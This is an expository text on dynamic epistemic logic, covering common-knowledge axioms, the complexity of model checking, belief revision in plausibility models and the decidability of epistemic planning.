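For action models, Baltag and colleagues use a similar rule with a separate χ for each event, and prove that the resulting system is complete and that an algorithm can decide which formulas are valid. But no system of this kind can prove everything that follows from an infinite list of assumptions. For example, the formulas E_G p, E_G² p, E_G³ p and so on together imply C_G p, but a proof can use only finitely many of them, and the example of the generals shows that no finite number is enough.

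### Relativised common knowledge

Johan van Benthem, Jan van Eijck and Barteld Kooi found a way to restore the reduction in 2006, by strengthening the language that describes the situation before the event. Their relativised common knowledge, C_G(φ, ψ), means that ψ is true at the end of every path that leads only to worlds where φ is true. Ordinary common knowledge C_G ψ is C_G(⊤, ψ). For announcements, the missing axiom is:

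[!φ]C_G ψ ↔ (φ → C_G(φ, [!φ]ψ))

In the three-world model, p is false at x, so the path from w through x to y doesn't affect whether C_G(p, [!p]q) is true at w. The formula is true there, as it should be. A similar axiom covers relativised common knowledge after an announcement, so we can once again remove every announcement from a formula.

C_G(φ, ψ) differs from "ψ is common knowledge after φ is announced", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example where φ is p and ψ is K_a p. After p is announced, everyone knows p at every remaining world, so K_a p is common knowledge. But in C_G(p, K_a p), K_a p is evaluated in the old model, where a may still consider it possible that p is false. The axiom avoids this problem by placing [!φ] in front of ψ.

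Action models need a still richer language, because a path in the updated model involves both worlds and events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's appendix on variants of action models describes the Logic of Communication and Change. The same three researchers built it on propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists designed for reasoning about programs. Here the programs describe paths along agents' arrows: a ; b means an a-arrow followed by a b-arrow, a ∪ b means either one, ?φ tests that φ is true, π* repeats the path π zero or more times, and π⁺ repeats it one or more times. The formula [π]ψ means that ψ is true at the end of every path that fits π.

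Take the private message to a again, with G = {a, b}. The common belief that results reduces to:

[A, e]C_G ψ ↔ (p → ([(a ; ?p)⁺][A, e]ψ ∧ [(a ; ?p)* ; b ; (a ∪ b)*][A, f]ψ))

The first part covers paths made only of a's arrows, which stay at event e and so reach only worlds where p is true. The second part covers paths that include one of b's arrows, which leads to event f, in which nothing happens, and every path then stays at f. An action model has finitely many events, so one can always write programs that keep track of the event in this way.

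### How hard the questions are to answer

The two main computational problems are *model checking*, deciding whether a formula is true at a given world of a given model, and *satisfiability*, deciding whether a formula is true at some world of some model. Satisfiability is closely related to proof, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Computer scientists classify such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

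- **P**: an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, such as the square or cube of the input size.
- **NP**: if the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE**: an algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time.
- **EXPTIME**: an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time.
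- **NEXPTIME**: if the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The evidence itself may be exponentially long.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Language | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements, one S5 agent | P | NP-complete |
| Announcements, several S5 agents | P | PSPACE-complete |
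| Announcements with common knowledge, several S5 agents | P | EXPTIME-complete |
| Action models, any Kripke models | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

Model checking is easy for announcements because they only delete worlds, so a program can carry out each announcement and continue with the worlds that remain. Action models can increase the number of worlds. An action model with two events that can always happen doubles it, so thirty such updates turn one world into more than a billion.

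Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved both results for action models. Their algorithm stores the original model and a list of the events so far, instead of building the updated models. To find which worlds an agent considers possible, it generates them one at a time and checks each event's precondition. It therefore uses polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

One can show that model checking is PSPACE-hard by translating a known PSPACE-complete problem into it. The problem is to decide whether statements of the form "for every value of p₁ there is a value of p₂ such that for every value of p₃ …" are true. A path of exactly i arrows to a world with no outgoing arrows represents the value "true" for pᵢ. One event adds this path and another leaves the model unchanged, so choosing between the events corresponds to choosing a value for pᵢ. The proof needs only one agent, and every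 event has the precondition ⊤.

The language for these proofs includes an operator for a choice between two events. Aucher and Schwarzentruber say that their NEXPTIME result depends on it, because without it their translation would be exponentially long. The PSPACE result depends less on such details. De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, prove that model checking is still PSPACE-hard with S5 models, two agents, one marked event in each action model and no changes to facts. If action models may have several marked events, any of which could be the real one, one agent is enough to make it PSPACE-hard.

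Repetition causes more serious problems. In the muddy children puzzle, the father repeats his request until someone steps forward, so it is natural to add an operator meaning "after any number of repetitions of this announcement". Miller and Moss proved in 2005 that the resulting logic cannot be recursively axiomatised, which means that no system of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check yields exactly the valid formulas. The puzzle can be solved without this operator, because we can write out the announcements for any given number of children. According to van Eijck, model checking is also undecidable if the language allows any number of repetitions of a choice among action models, because this amounts to finding a plan, which is an undecidable problem.

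### Proofs that keep the events

The reduction axioms make completeness easy to prove, but they are a poor way to find proofs because formulas can grow exponentially when translated. Aucher and Schwarzentruber instead use a *tableau* method, which tests a formula by trying to build a model where it is false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the formula is valid. Each line of the tableau records a world, the events that have happened there and a formula that must now be true, so the method doesn't need to translate the events away.

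Proof theorists also want a *sequent calculus*, whose rules break a formula into its parts. Such systems often start with a rule called cut, which lets a proof use an intermediate lemma. A program searching for a proof would have to guess the lemma, so proof theorists try to show that cuts are never needed. In 2026, Liu and Sano published sequent calculi for action models, with rules that correspond to the reduction axioms. Liu and Sano can remove all cuts when knowledge obeys only positive and negative introspection, but for S5 some cuts remain.

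Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026), in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, remove all cuts for S5 without using reduction axioms. In their calculus, one part of the notation represents a world, and several such parts side by side represent the worlds of a model. Each world can also have copies, labelled with the events that have happened, which represent it in the updated models. A proof can therefore move between the situations before and after an event, as the truth clause does. The rules are also invertible, so applying one while searching for a proof never turns a provable goal into an unprovable one. Deciding validity is still computationally hard, since it is already PSPACE-complete for announcements among several agents.

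### Checking without listing the worlds

People often need to check a particular puzzle or security protocol instead of proving a general law. DEMO, a model checker by van Eijck, updates Kripke models with action models and evaluates formulas in the result. Aucher and Schwarzentruber report that DEMO runs at least as fast as model checkers based on other frameworks, and often faster, on the same problems. But a Kripke model has to list every world, and the number grows very quickly. Forty children who may or may not be muddy give more than a trillion worlds.

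A newer program, SMCDEL, describes the worlds instead of listing them. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, explain how its *knowledge structures* work. For S5 knowledge, a structure has three parts:

- a vocabulary, which lists the basic facts
- a state law, a formula that is true at exactly the worlds in the model
- for each agent, a list of the facts that the agent observes

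For the muddy children, the vocabulary has one fact per child, and each child observes every fact except the one about themselves. After the father speaks, the state law is "at least one child is muddy". An agent knows φ if φ is true in every state that obeys the law and agrees with the actual state on the facts the agent observes. To model an announcement, the program translates it into a formula about basic facts and adds that formula to the law. For private messages and false beliefs, a formula for each agent replaces the list of observed facts and specifies which pairs of states that agent's arrows connect.

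SMCDEL stores these formulas as *binary decision diagrams*, which are flowcharts that test one fact at a time and include any repeated part only once. After the father has asked 19 times without anyone stepping forward, the law for forty children is "at least 20 are muddy". More than 600 billion worlds satisfy this law, but its diagram needs only 420 tests. Behnke and colleagues report that symbolic structures outperform ordinary Kripke models in benchmarks. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) extends SMCDEL with a variant of these diagrams that omits tests of facts that must be false, and compares diagram sizes on three well-known examples.

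Model checking with these short descriptions is still hard in the worst case. Behnke and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete on knowledge structures, even for formulas without events. On a Kripke model the problem is in P, but there the input lists every world.

Diagrams can also become very large. Suppose a vocabulary has forty facts, p₁ to p₄₀, and somebody announces that p₁ and p₂₁ are both true, or p₂ and p₂₂ are, and so on up to p₂₀ and p₄₀. If the questions in the diagram follow numerical order, it needs about two million of them, because it has to distinguish the possible combinations of the first twenty answers. Putting the two questions about each pair next to each other would keep the diagram small, but a program has to find a good order first. Behnke and colleagues give another algorithm, which keeps a list of the announcements instead of updating the law. It needs only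 a polynomial amount of memory, but it has to go through all the possible states, more than a trillion in this case, each time it evaluates a K operator.

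## What happens when new information contradicts a belief?

In the models used so far, an agent who receives information that contradicts its beliefs can end up believing everything, because the update deletes every world the agent considered possible. To let agents change their minds, logicians rank the worlds by plausibility. The ranking determines what an agent believes after it learns that it was wrong.

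A version of the muddy children scene by Baltag and colleagues shows the breakdown. This time child c really is asleep while a and b, the two muddy children, tell each other that neither knows whether their own forehead is muddy. This is a completely private announcement with two events, *whisper* and *nothing*, and whichever occurs, c thinks it was *nothing*. Afterwards the actual world is (110, *whisper*), where a and b have each worked out that they are muddy. From there, c's arrows lead to (110, *nothing*) and (111, *nothing*), where neither a nor b has worked this out.

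When c wakes up, a and b announce that they know whether they are muddy. This is false at both worlds c considers possible, so the announcement deletes them. Only the actual world remains, and c has no arrow from it, not even back to itself. She therefore believes every formula, including both that her forehead is muddy and that it is clean. Baltag and colleagues thought that a real child would suspect cheating or a miscalculation.

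This failure of seriality, also seen in the museum example, happens whenever someone truthfully announces that p is false to an agent a who believes p. By the reduction axiom, [!¬p]B_a φ is equivalent to ¬p → B_a [!¬p]φ. If a believes p, then [!¬p]φ is true at every world a considers possible, whatever φ is.

One could forbid announcements that contradict an agent's beliefs, but people often learn that they were wrong. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, consider such fixes ad hoc and change the models instead. The arrows in the original models show which worlds an agent considers possible, but not which worlds it would consider possible if it had to rule those out.

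### Ranking the worlds

A plausibility model M = (W, ≤, V) has worlds and basic facts, like a Kripke model, but each agent a has a ranking ≤_a in place of arrows. Here w ≤_a v means that a finds w at least as plausible as v. The ranking must satisfy three conditions:

- It is reflexive and transitive.
- If a chain of a's comparisons connects two worlds, a can also compare them directly.
- Every non-empty set of worlds contains at least one that is most plausible, so the worlds cannot go on getting more plausible for ever.

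Agent a's cell at world w is the set of worlds that a can compare with w, including w itself. These are the worlds that a's information does not exclude. The actual world is always in its own cell, so an agent can find the truth very implausible without ruling it out.

These models can represent several attitudes at once.

| Attitude | Formula | True at w when φ is true at |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | B_a φ | the most plausible worlds in the cell |
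| Conditional belief | B_a^ψ φ | the most plausible worlds in the cell where ψ is true |
| Defeasible knowledge | □_a φ | every world at least as plausible as w |
| Infallible knowledge | K_a φ | every world in the cell |

An agent's conditional belief given ψ is what it would believe if it learned that ψ was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the two kinds of knowledge in terms of conditional belief. An agent knows φ infallibly if it believes φ conditional on every piece of information, true or false, and defeasibly if it believes φ conditional on every true piece of information. Many writers call defeasible knowledge "safe belief".

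True information can destroy a true belief, as an example adapted from van Benthem and Smets shows. A commuter on a strike day considers three worlds possible, listed from most to least plausible:

| World | What is happening |
|---|---|
| u | the train is running on time |
| v | the train is cancelled |
| w (actual) | the train is running late |

Let r be "the train is running". The commuter believes r because it is true at u, and at w this belief is correct. Someone then truthfully says "The train is not on time", which leaves only v and w. Since v is more plausible than w, the commuter now wrongly believes that the train is cancelled. The commuter therefore believed r at w without defeasibly knowing it.

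If the train had been on time, the commuter would have defeasibly known r, since no other world is as plausible as u. The commuter cannot tell these situations apart. At w the commuter does not defeasibly know r, but also does not defeasibly know that they lack this knowledge, because they have it at the more plausible world u. Defeasible knowledge therefore lacks negative introspection, as does knowledge in Stalnaker's logic. Stalnaker's definition of belief also holds here if "know" means "defeasibly know".

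A public announcement in a plausibility model still deletes worlds, and those that remain keep their ranking. The reduction axiom for belief becomes:

[!φ]B_a ψ ↔ (φ → B_a^φ [!φ]ψ)

After φ is announced, the most plausible remaining worlds are those that were the most plausible φ-worlds before. An agent who was sure that a museum was open and then hears that it is closed now believes that it is closed.

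However, if an announcement was mistaken, nothing the agent hears later can bring back the worlds it deleted. In *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, van Benthem (2007) therefore distinguishes hard information, which deletes worlds, from soft information, which only changes their order of plausibility. In a card game, seeing the ace of spades on the table is hard information that nobody holds it, while seeing an opponent smile is soft information that they hold a trump card.

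### The action-priority update

In *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008), Baltag and Smets also rank events. A plausibility action model gives each agent a ranking of the possible events, under the same three conditions, in place of arrows. Their action-priority update pairs worlds with events and leaves basic facts alone, as the product update does for remarks and glances, but has a new rule for the rankings. Agent a finds (v, f) at least as plausible as (w, e) in either of two cases:

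- v and w are in the same cell for a, and a finds f strictly more plausible than e.
- a finds f and e equally plausible, and v at least as plausible as w.

The ranking of events takes priority, and the old ranking of worlds only breaks ties. If the old ranking of worlds came first, an agent who ranked every p-world above every other world would still do so after any message, so no soft message could convince the agent that p was false. Giving priority to the event also matches the usual assumption in theories of belief revision that new information overrides conflicting old beliefs.

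The ranking of events includes how far the agent trusts the source, so this rule doesn't make agents gullible. Suppose a stranger tells agent a that p. The modeller represents this with two events, one in which p is true and one in which p is false. If a trusts the stranger, the first event ranks higher and a comes to believe p. If a thinks the stranger is a liar, the second ranks higher and a comes to believe ¬p. If a has no idea whether to trust the stranger, the events rank equally and a's beliefs stay as they were.

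A more serious weakness of the rule is that even a slight difference in plausibility between two events outweighs any difference in plausibility between the worlds. Van Benthem and Smets make a similar complaint about theories in which the latest message always takes priority, since one message can then abruptly override long experience.

The sleeping child, c, ranks *nothing* above *whisper*, but both events are in the same cell. After the whispering, she considers four worlds possible. She ranks (110, *nothing*) and (111, *nothing*) as most plausible, above (110, *whisper*) and (111, *whisper*), so she still believes that nothing happened. When a and b announce that they know whether they are muddy, only (110, *whisper*) survives, because a and b would not know in the other three worlds. So c concludes that they whispered and that her own forehead is clean.

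She is certain of this only because the model includes no alternative but whispering. To represent a child who also suspects that a and b miscalculated, the modeller would have to add an event for that.

### Two ways of changing one's mind

Suppose someone has lost a key. Let p be "the key is in the coat" and q be "the key is in the drawer". The person considers three worlds possible, in this order:

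1. x, where the key is in the coat (p is true and q is false)
2. y, where it is in the drawer (p is false and q is true)
3. z, where it is in neither place (both are false)

The actual world is z. A friend says, "It's not in your coat." The person believes the friend but allows for a mistake, so this is soft information. There are two well-known ways to change the ranking in response:

- A *lexicographic upgrade* with φ moves every φ-world above every other world and otherwise keeps the old order.
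- A *conservative upgrade* with φ moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the top and otherwise keeps the old order.

Van Benthem compares a lexicographic upgrade to a revolution that makes an underclass the upper class, and a conservative upgrade to a regime that co-opts the leaders of the underclass and leaves the rest of society unchanged.

The friend then adds, "It's not in the drawer either."

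| Moment | Ranking after lexicographic upgrades | Ranking after conservative upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| After "not p" | y, z, x | y, x, z |
| After "not q" | z, x, y | x, y, z |

After the first message, both kinds of agent believe that the key is in the drawer. After the second, the lexicographic agent correctly believes that it is in neither place. The conservative agent has returned to the original ranking and again believes that the key is in the coat, although the friend said otherwise and never took it back. Neither agent's final belief would change if the second message were hard information that deleted y.

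Van Benthem's reduction axioms for the two upgrades, simplified here to statements about basic facts, explain the difference. After a lexicographic upgrade with φ, an agent believes conditional on ψ whatever it previously believed conditional on φ and ψ together, if they can both be true. The lexicographic agent therefore combines "not p" with "not q". After a conservative upgrade, the agent combines φ with ψ only if ψ is true in at least one of the most plausible φ-worlds. The most plausible world where the key is not in the coat is y, where the key is in the drawer, so the conservative agent discards the first message when it receives "not q".

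The action-priority update can reproduce both the lexicographic and the conservative upgrade. For the lexicographic upgrade with ¬p, the event model has one event with precondition ¬p and a less plausible one with precondition p. For a single agent's conservative upgrade, the preconditions are "this is one of the agent's most plausible ¬p-worlds" and its negation. With n agents, whose most plausible worlds may differ, the conservative upgrade needs 2ⁿ events.

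Which upgrade is better depends on what the message tells the agent. A lexicographic upgrade gives the agent what van Benthem and Smets call a strong belief, since every world that fits the message now ranks above every world that does not. This suits a message from a friend who has searched the coat. The conservative upgrade changes the ranking only as much as needed to make the agent believe the message, so the agent may lose the belief at the next surprise. Van Ditmarsch's *Prolegomena to dynamic logic for belief revision* (2005) presents five ways of revising beliefs, and van Benthem cites a list of 27.

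### The AGM postulates

Philosophers and computer scientists studied belief revision before dynamic epistemic logicians did. Their standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It lists postulates that any rational revision should satisfy, but doesn't describe a mechanism for changing beliefs. An agent's beliefs form a set T of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. T + φ is the result of adding φ and whatever then follows, and T ∗ φ is the result of revising T so that it includes φ.

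| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Closure | T ∗ φ contains all its logical consequences |
| Success | T ∗ φ contains φ |
| Inclusion | T ∗ φ contains nothing that is not in T + φ |
| Vacuity | If T does not contain ¬φ, then T ∗ φ is T + φ |
| Consistency | T ∗ φ is consistent if φ is |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision |
| Superexpansion | T ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) contains nothing that is not in (T ∗ φ) + ψ |
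| Subexpansion | If T ∗ φ does not contain ¬ψ, then T ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) contains everything in (T ∗ φ) + ψ |

For sentences about basic facts, conditional belief in a plausibility model satisfies these postulates if the agent's cell includes a world for every consistent sentence. Vacuity, for example, holds because if the agent does not believe ¬φ, then φ is true in some of its most plausible worlds. Those worlds are then the most plausible φ-worlds, so the agent keeps all its old beliefs and adds φ, along with whatever follows from φ and the old beliefs together.

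The postulates cover only one revision at a time and only plain beliefs, so they don't decide between the two upgrades, which agree after one message. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for successive revisions in 1997, and Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher later added a stronger one called Independence. It requires the agent to keep believing the first message after the second, unless the second message alone would have made the agent believe that the first was false. Even Independence permits both outcomes in the key example, because hearing only "not in the drawer" would have made the agent believe that the key was in the coat.

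The success postulate requires an agent to believe whatever it has just learned. It fails for Moore sentences, so Van Benthem and Smets call it the most controversial postulate in dynamic epistemic logic, even though it looks the most obvious. Suppose p is true, but agent a finds the world where p is false more plausible. Let μ be "p is true and a does not believe it". Then μ is true at the actual world and false at the other.

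Someone now tells agent a that μ, and a upgrades lexicographically. The actual world becomes the most plausible, so a believes p. This makes μ false in both worlds, and because a knows its own beliefs, it believes that μ is false. So a does not believe the sentence it has just accepted, even though the revision worked as it should.

The AGM theory avoids this problem by considering only beliefs about basic facts. For such beliefs, van Benthem derives Success from the reduction axioms, showing that if φ is possible, a believes φ after a lexicographic upgrade with φ. For sentences about beliefs, Success depends on the kind of revision. Static revision, described by conditional belief, concerns what was true before the agent learned the new information. Success holds here because μ is true in every μ-world, which makes B_a^μ μ always true. Dynamic revision concerns what is true afterwards, and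 Success can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares static revision to studying a photograph of one's past self, since new information can change what one thinks of the person in the picture but not the picture. Baltag, Fiutek and Smets argue that a correct logic of dynamic revision has to give up Success.

A puzzle about conditionals has a similar source. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people judge "if A, then B" by hypothetically adding A to what they know and then judging B. Gärdenfors proved that an agent's belief set cannot contain such conditionals and also obey the AGM postulates. According to van Benthem and Smets, Ramsey's test treats an agent's beliefs about its own dispositions like beliefs about facts. But an introspective agent already knows how it would revise its beliefs, so it cannot accept a hypothesis that contradicts this knowledge.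 The test works for basic facts, because the reduction axiom simplifies to [!φ]B_a ψ ↔ (φ → B_a^φ ψ).

### Revising beliefs that several agents share in one model

AGM theory describes one agent. Thielscher and Son generalise its postulates to several agents whose beliefs are represented by a single Kripke model, without any ranking. A revision makes one agent believe a factual statement. To decide whether one state contains no more beliefs than another, they compare only what each agent believes about basic facts. They can't compare all true formulas, because every formula or its negation is true in each epistemic state, so one state's true formulas can never be a proper subset of another's.

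The consistency requirement becomes two postulates. If φ is consistent, a's new beliefs must be consistent, and no other agent whose beliefs were consistent may end up with contradictory ones. The postulates don't limit how agents change their beliefs about one another's beliefs.

Adding a belief without giving any up is fairly simple. The modeller copies the model and adds a new actual world. From that world, agent a's arrows lead into the copy, where a considers only φ-worlds possible, and everyone else's arrows lead into the original. If a had already ruled out φ, a is left with no arrows, as the sleeping child was.

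Thielscher and Son then define three ways to revise beliefs. Their *full-meet operator* adds φ if a does not believe ¬φ. Otherwise it discards the model, starts again from one in which it is common knowledge that nobody believes anything except tautologies, and then adds φ. The operator satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates, but it is drastic. When a changes its mind, b also loses all its beliefs about the world and becomes convinced that a has no opinion.

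The *event-based operator* uses an action model with five events. If agent a does not believe ¬φ, a drops the worlds where φ is false. If a does believe ¬φ, a keeps all the worlds it considers possible, but the update changes the facts in each of them just enough to make φ true. The other agents think nothing has happened. This operator also satisfies the AGM postulates and does not change the other agents' beliefs.

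The two operators do less well on the generalised postulates for successive revisions. The table states these for two messages to the same agent.

| Postulate | What it requires | Full-meet | Event-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If the second message implies the first, the first makes no difference | yes | only under restrictions |
| DP2 | If the second message contradicts the first, the first makes no difference | no | only under restrictions |
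| DP3 | If the second message alone would make the agent believe the first, the agent believes the first after both | yes | yes |
| DP4 | If the second message alone would not make the agent reject the first, the agent does not reject it after both | yes | if the agent's beliefs were consistent |
| Independence | In the same case, the agent still believes the first message after both | no | if the agent's beliefs were consistent |

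The full-meet operator fails DP2 because a contradiction erases all earlier beliefs. Suppose a has no opinion about where the key is but has many other beliefs. If a hears only "not in the coat", it adds this to its beliefs. If a first hears "in the coat" and then "not in the coat", the second message erases all of a's other beliefs, and everyone else's. The restrictions on the event-based operator arise because it first removes the agent's uncertainty, so the worlds it drops after one message are no longer available for the next.

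A third operator keeps every world but changes the facts in those that agent a considers possible, so that φ holds there. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every postulate as long as the rule for changing a single world obeys the classical postulates.

An example suggests that the result needs a further condition. Suppose agent a believes only that Ann and Bob are either both at home or both out, and then learns that Ann is at home. Vacuity requires a to conclude that Bob is at home too. But the operator keeps the world where both are out and changes only Ann's location in it, so a now considers it possible that Ann is at home without Bob. That would be correct if Ann had just come home, but a has only learned where she already was.

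A Kripke model without a ranking doesn't contain the information that revision needs. Thielscher and Son point out that plausibility models build in each agent's policy for revising its beliefs, while their own agents have none. The revision operator therefore has to either erase beliefs or alter worlds. For example, if the person with the lost key considers only x possible and learns that the key is not in the coat, the event-based operator changes p in x and nothing else. The person then believes that the key is in neither the coat nor the drawer.

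### Degrees of belief

A ranking shows which of two worlds is more plausible but not by how much, whereas probabilities can show both. However, defining belief as a probability of at least 99 per cent leads to a contradiction if an agent also believes the conjunction of its beliefs. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the agent would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, while also believing that one will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* uses this argument to equate belief with probability 1.

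If believing something means giving it probability 1, a false belief gives the truth probability 0, and the ordinary formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, instead use a theory that takes conditional probabilities as basic. In the key example, x can have probability 1, and y can still have probability 1 given that the key is not in the coat. Every plausibility model corresponds to a model of this kind in which the same formulas about knowledge and belief are true, and vice versa. To compare two outcomes, the update multiplies the relative probability of their worlds by that of their events, unless the agent is certain which of the two events happened. In that case the events alone determine the comparison, as in the action-priority update.

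Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi multiply three probabilities: how likely a world was beforehand, how often the event occurs in such a world, and how likely the agent thinks it is that it observed this event. Suppose an opponent holds a trump card with probability 25 per cent, and smiles 80 per cent of the time when holding one and 20 per cent when not. A clear smile raises the probability of a trump card to 57 per cent. If the observer is only 90 per cent sure that it was a smile, the probability rises only to 49 per cent. This rule can weigh a new message against long experience, which a ranking cannot do. But a world with probability 0 always stays at 0, so the rule doesn't help an agent who was certain of something false.

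## Can agents use the logic to plan?

An agent can plan with dynamic epistemic logic by searching for a sequence of actions whose product updates lead to a state where its goal is true. But no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem, whether such a sequence exists.

Planning is an old branch of artificial intelligence. In classical planning, a state is a list of facts, an action changes some of them, and a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal. This works for delivering parcels, but a list of facts cannot express a goal such as "Ann knows p, and Bob does not know that she knows it". Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, replace the lists with epistemic states and use action models as the actions. An epistemic planning problem then has three parts:

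- an initial epistemic state s₀
- a finite set of actions, each of which is an action model with its real event marked
- a goal, which is a formula φ

A plan is a finite sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in which each action can happen when its turn comes and after which φ is true, that is, φ is true in s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ a₂ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ. The plan existence problem is to decide whether a given planning problem has a plan.

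### Two plans of two steps

In Bolander and Andersen's simplest example, an agent wants a closed box to be empty but doesn't know whether there is anything in it. The model has two worlds, one where the box is full and one where it is empty.

An outside modeller would mark one of these worlds as the actual one, but the planning agent can't. Bolander and Andersen therefore allow an epistemic state to have several marked worlds, here both of them, and an action to have several marked events. A goal counts as reached only if it is true at every marked world. An action is applicable only if, at every marked world, at least one of its marked events can happen.

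| Action | Event | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | the agent opens the box and sees that it is full | full | open |
| *open* | the agent opens the box and sees that it is empty | not full | open |
| *empty* | the agent takes out the contents | full and open | not full |
| *empty* | the agent leaves the box as it is | not full | ⊤ |

The agent cannot start with *empty*, because at the world where the box is full it is also closed, so neither event can happen there. It can start with *open*, which removes its arrows between the two worlds. Both worlds are still marked, because while planning, the agent knows that it will see what is in the box, but not what it will see. Now *empty* is applicable, and afterwards the box is empty at both worlds, so the plan is *open*, then *empty*. The agent doesn't need a separate plan for each case, because the epistemic state contains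 both.

With a second agent, the goal can involve secrecy. In the card game, suppose Ann has told Bob that her card is red, which leaves the worlds rr and rw. Bob can tell them apart and Ann can't. Bob is in the room with his card face down on the table. Ann wants to find out its colour without Bob knowing that she has. If q stands for "Ann knows whether Bob's card is red", her goal is q ∧ ¬K_b q. She has three actions:

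- *look*: Ann turns the card over in front of Bob, which is possible only while he is in the room.
- *send*: Ann sends Bob out to fetch drinks.
- *peek*: Ann looks at the card while Bob is out. Bob cannot tell whether she saw a red card, saw a white one or did not look.

No single action reaches the goal. After *look*, q is true but Bob knows it. After *send*, Ann still doesn't know the colour, and *peek* is not applicable while Bob is in the room. The sequence *send*, *peek* reaches the goal. It leads to the four worlds in which Bob cannot tell whether Ann has looked, two of which are marked.

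| Marked world | Is q true? | Worlds Bob considers possible there | Is q true at all of these? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (rr, *red*) | yes | (rr, *red*), (rr, *none*) | no, it is false at (rr, *none*) |
| (rw, *white*) | yes | (rw, *white*), (rw, *none*) | no, it is false at (rw, *none*) |

A plan that started with *look* could never succeed. Bob would know q, and since agents have perfect recall and the card's colour doesn't change, none of these actions could make him lose that knowledge.

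### Why the search can run for ever

The simplest way to find a plan is breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. It eventually finds a plan if one exists, but otherwise it stops only if it runs out of new states to explore.

In classical planning the search always ends because there are finitely many states. Ten facts, for example, allow only 1,024. Bolander and Andersen prove that the search also ends for a single agent with S5 knowledge. In that setting, worlds are grouped into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. Two worlds in the same cell with the same basic facts are bisimilar, so the planner can merge them. Three facts can be combined in eight ways, which allows 255 different cells. Each epistemic state is a collection of these cells, so the number of states is finite and the planner can detect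 when it has seen them all.

With several agents, the number of states can be infinite, as another of Bolander and Andersen's examples shows. A philosopher, a computer scientist and a mathematician share a car. The philosopher realises that the lights are still on and that the battery must be flat. The others don't know about the lights, but everyone knows that if the lights are on, the battery is flat. From now on, the philosopher can repeatedly do one of three things:

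1. tell the computer scientist that the lights are on
2. go to the car and make sure the lights are off
3. tell the mathematician that the lights are on

The mathematician cannot tell the first action from the second, and the computer scientist cannot tell the second from the third.

Suppose the philosopher tells the computer scientist that the battery is flat, and then tells the mathematician. The mathematician can reason that the lights must still be on, so the philosopher's first action was not switching them off. It was not telling the mathematician either, so it must have been telling the computer scientist, who therefore also knows that the battery is flat. The computer scientist does not know that the mathematician has worked this out, because as far as the computer scientist knows, the philosopher's second action was switching off the lights.

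If the philosopher does the same again, the mathematician knows that the computer scientist knows that the mathematician knows that the computer scientist knows that the battery is flat. Each further round adds two levels. The resulting states all differ in what the agents know, so the planner cannot merge them. No sequence of these actions makes it common knowledge that the battery is flat, so a breadth-first search for a plan with that goal would never end.

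### Which problems an algorithm can decide

Bolander and Andersen prove that no algorithm, whether breadth-first search or a better one, can always tell whether a goal is reachable in problems with several agents. They translate any Turing machine, an idealised computer, into a planning problem. Worlds represent the cells of the machine's memory tape, actions represent its steps, and the goal is that the machine has stopped. A method for deciding whether a plan exists would therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

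Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable. Achilleos summarises the results by what the preconditions and postconditions may contain. A precondition of modal depth 1, such as "Ann knows that the box is full", has a knowledge operator but none inside another.

| Preconditions | Postconditions | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| facts only | facts only | decidable |
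| modal depth up to 1 | facts only | undecidable |
| modal depth up to 2 | none | undecidable |
| modal depth up to 1 | none | undecidable |

The last row was an open question until Achilleos settled it in 2026.

The philosopher's three actions belong in the first row, although they lead to infinitely many states. Having infinitely many states does not by itself make a problem undecidable, because a finite description can sometimes cover them all. Algorithms for the decidable cases usually rely on finding such a description or showing that there are only finitely many states.

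### Turning a domino puzzle into a planning problem

Achilleos's proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that the logician Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. The puzzle gives a finite set of dominoes, each with one string of 0s and 1s on the top half and another on the bottom. The player may use each domino as often as they like and has to lay some in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. For example:

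| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The row 1, 3, 2, 3 is a solution, because both halves spell 101110011. No algorithm can determine for every set of dominoes whether it has a solution.

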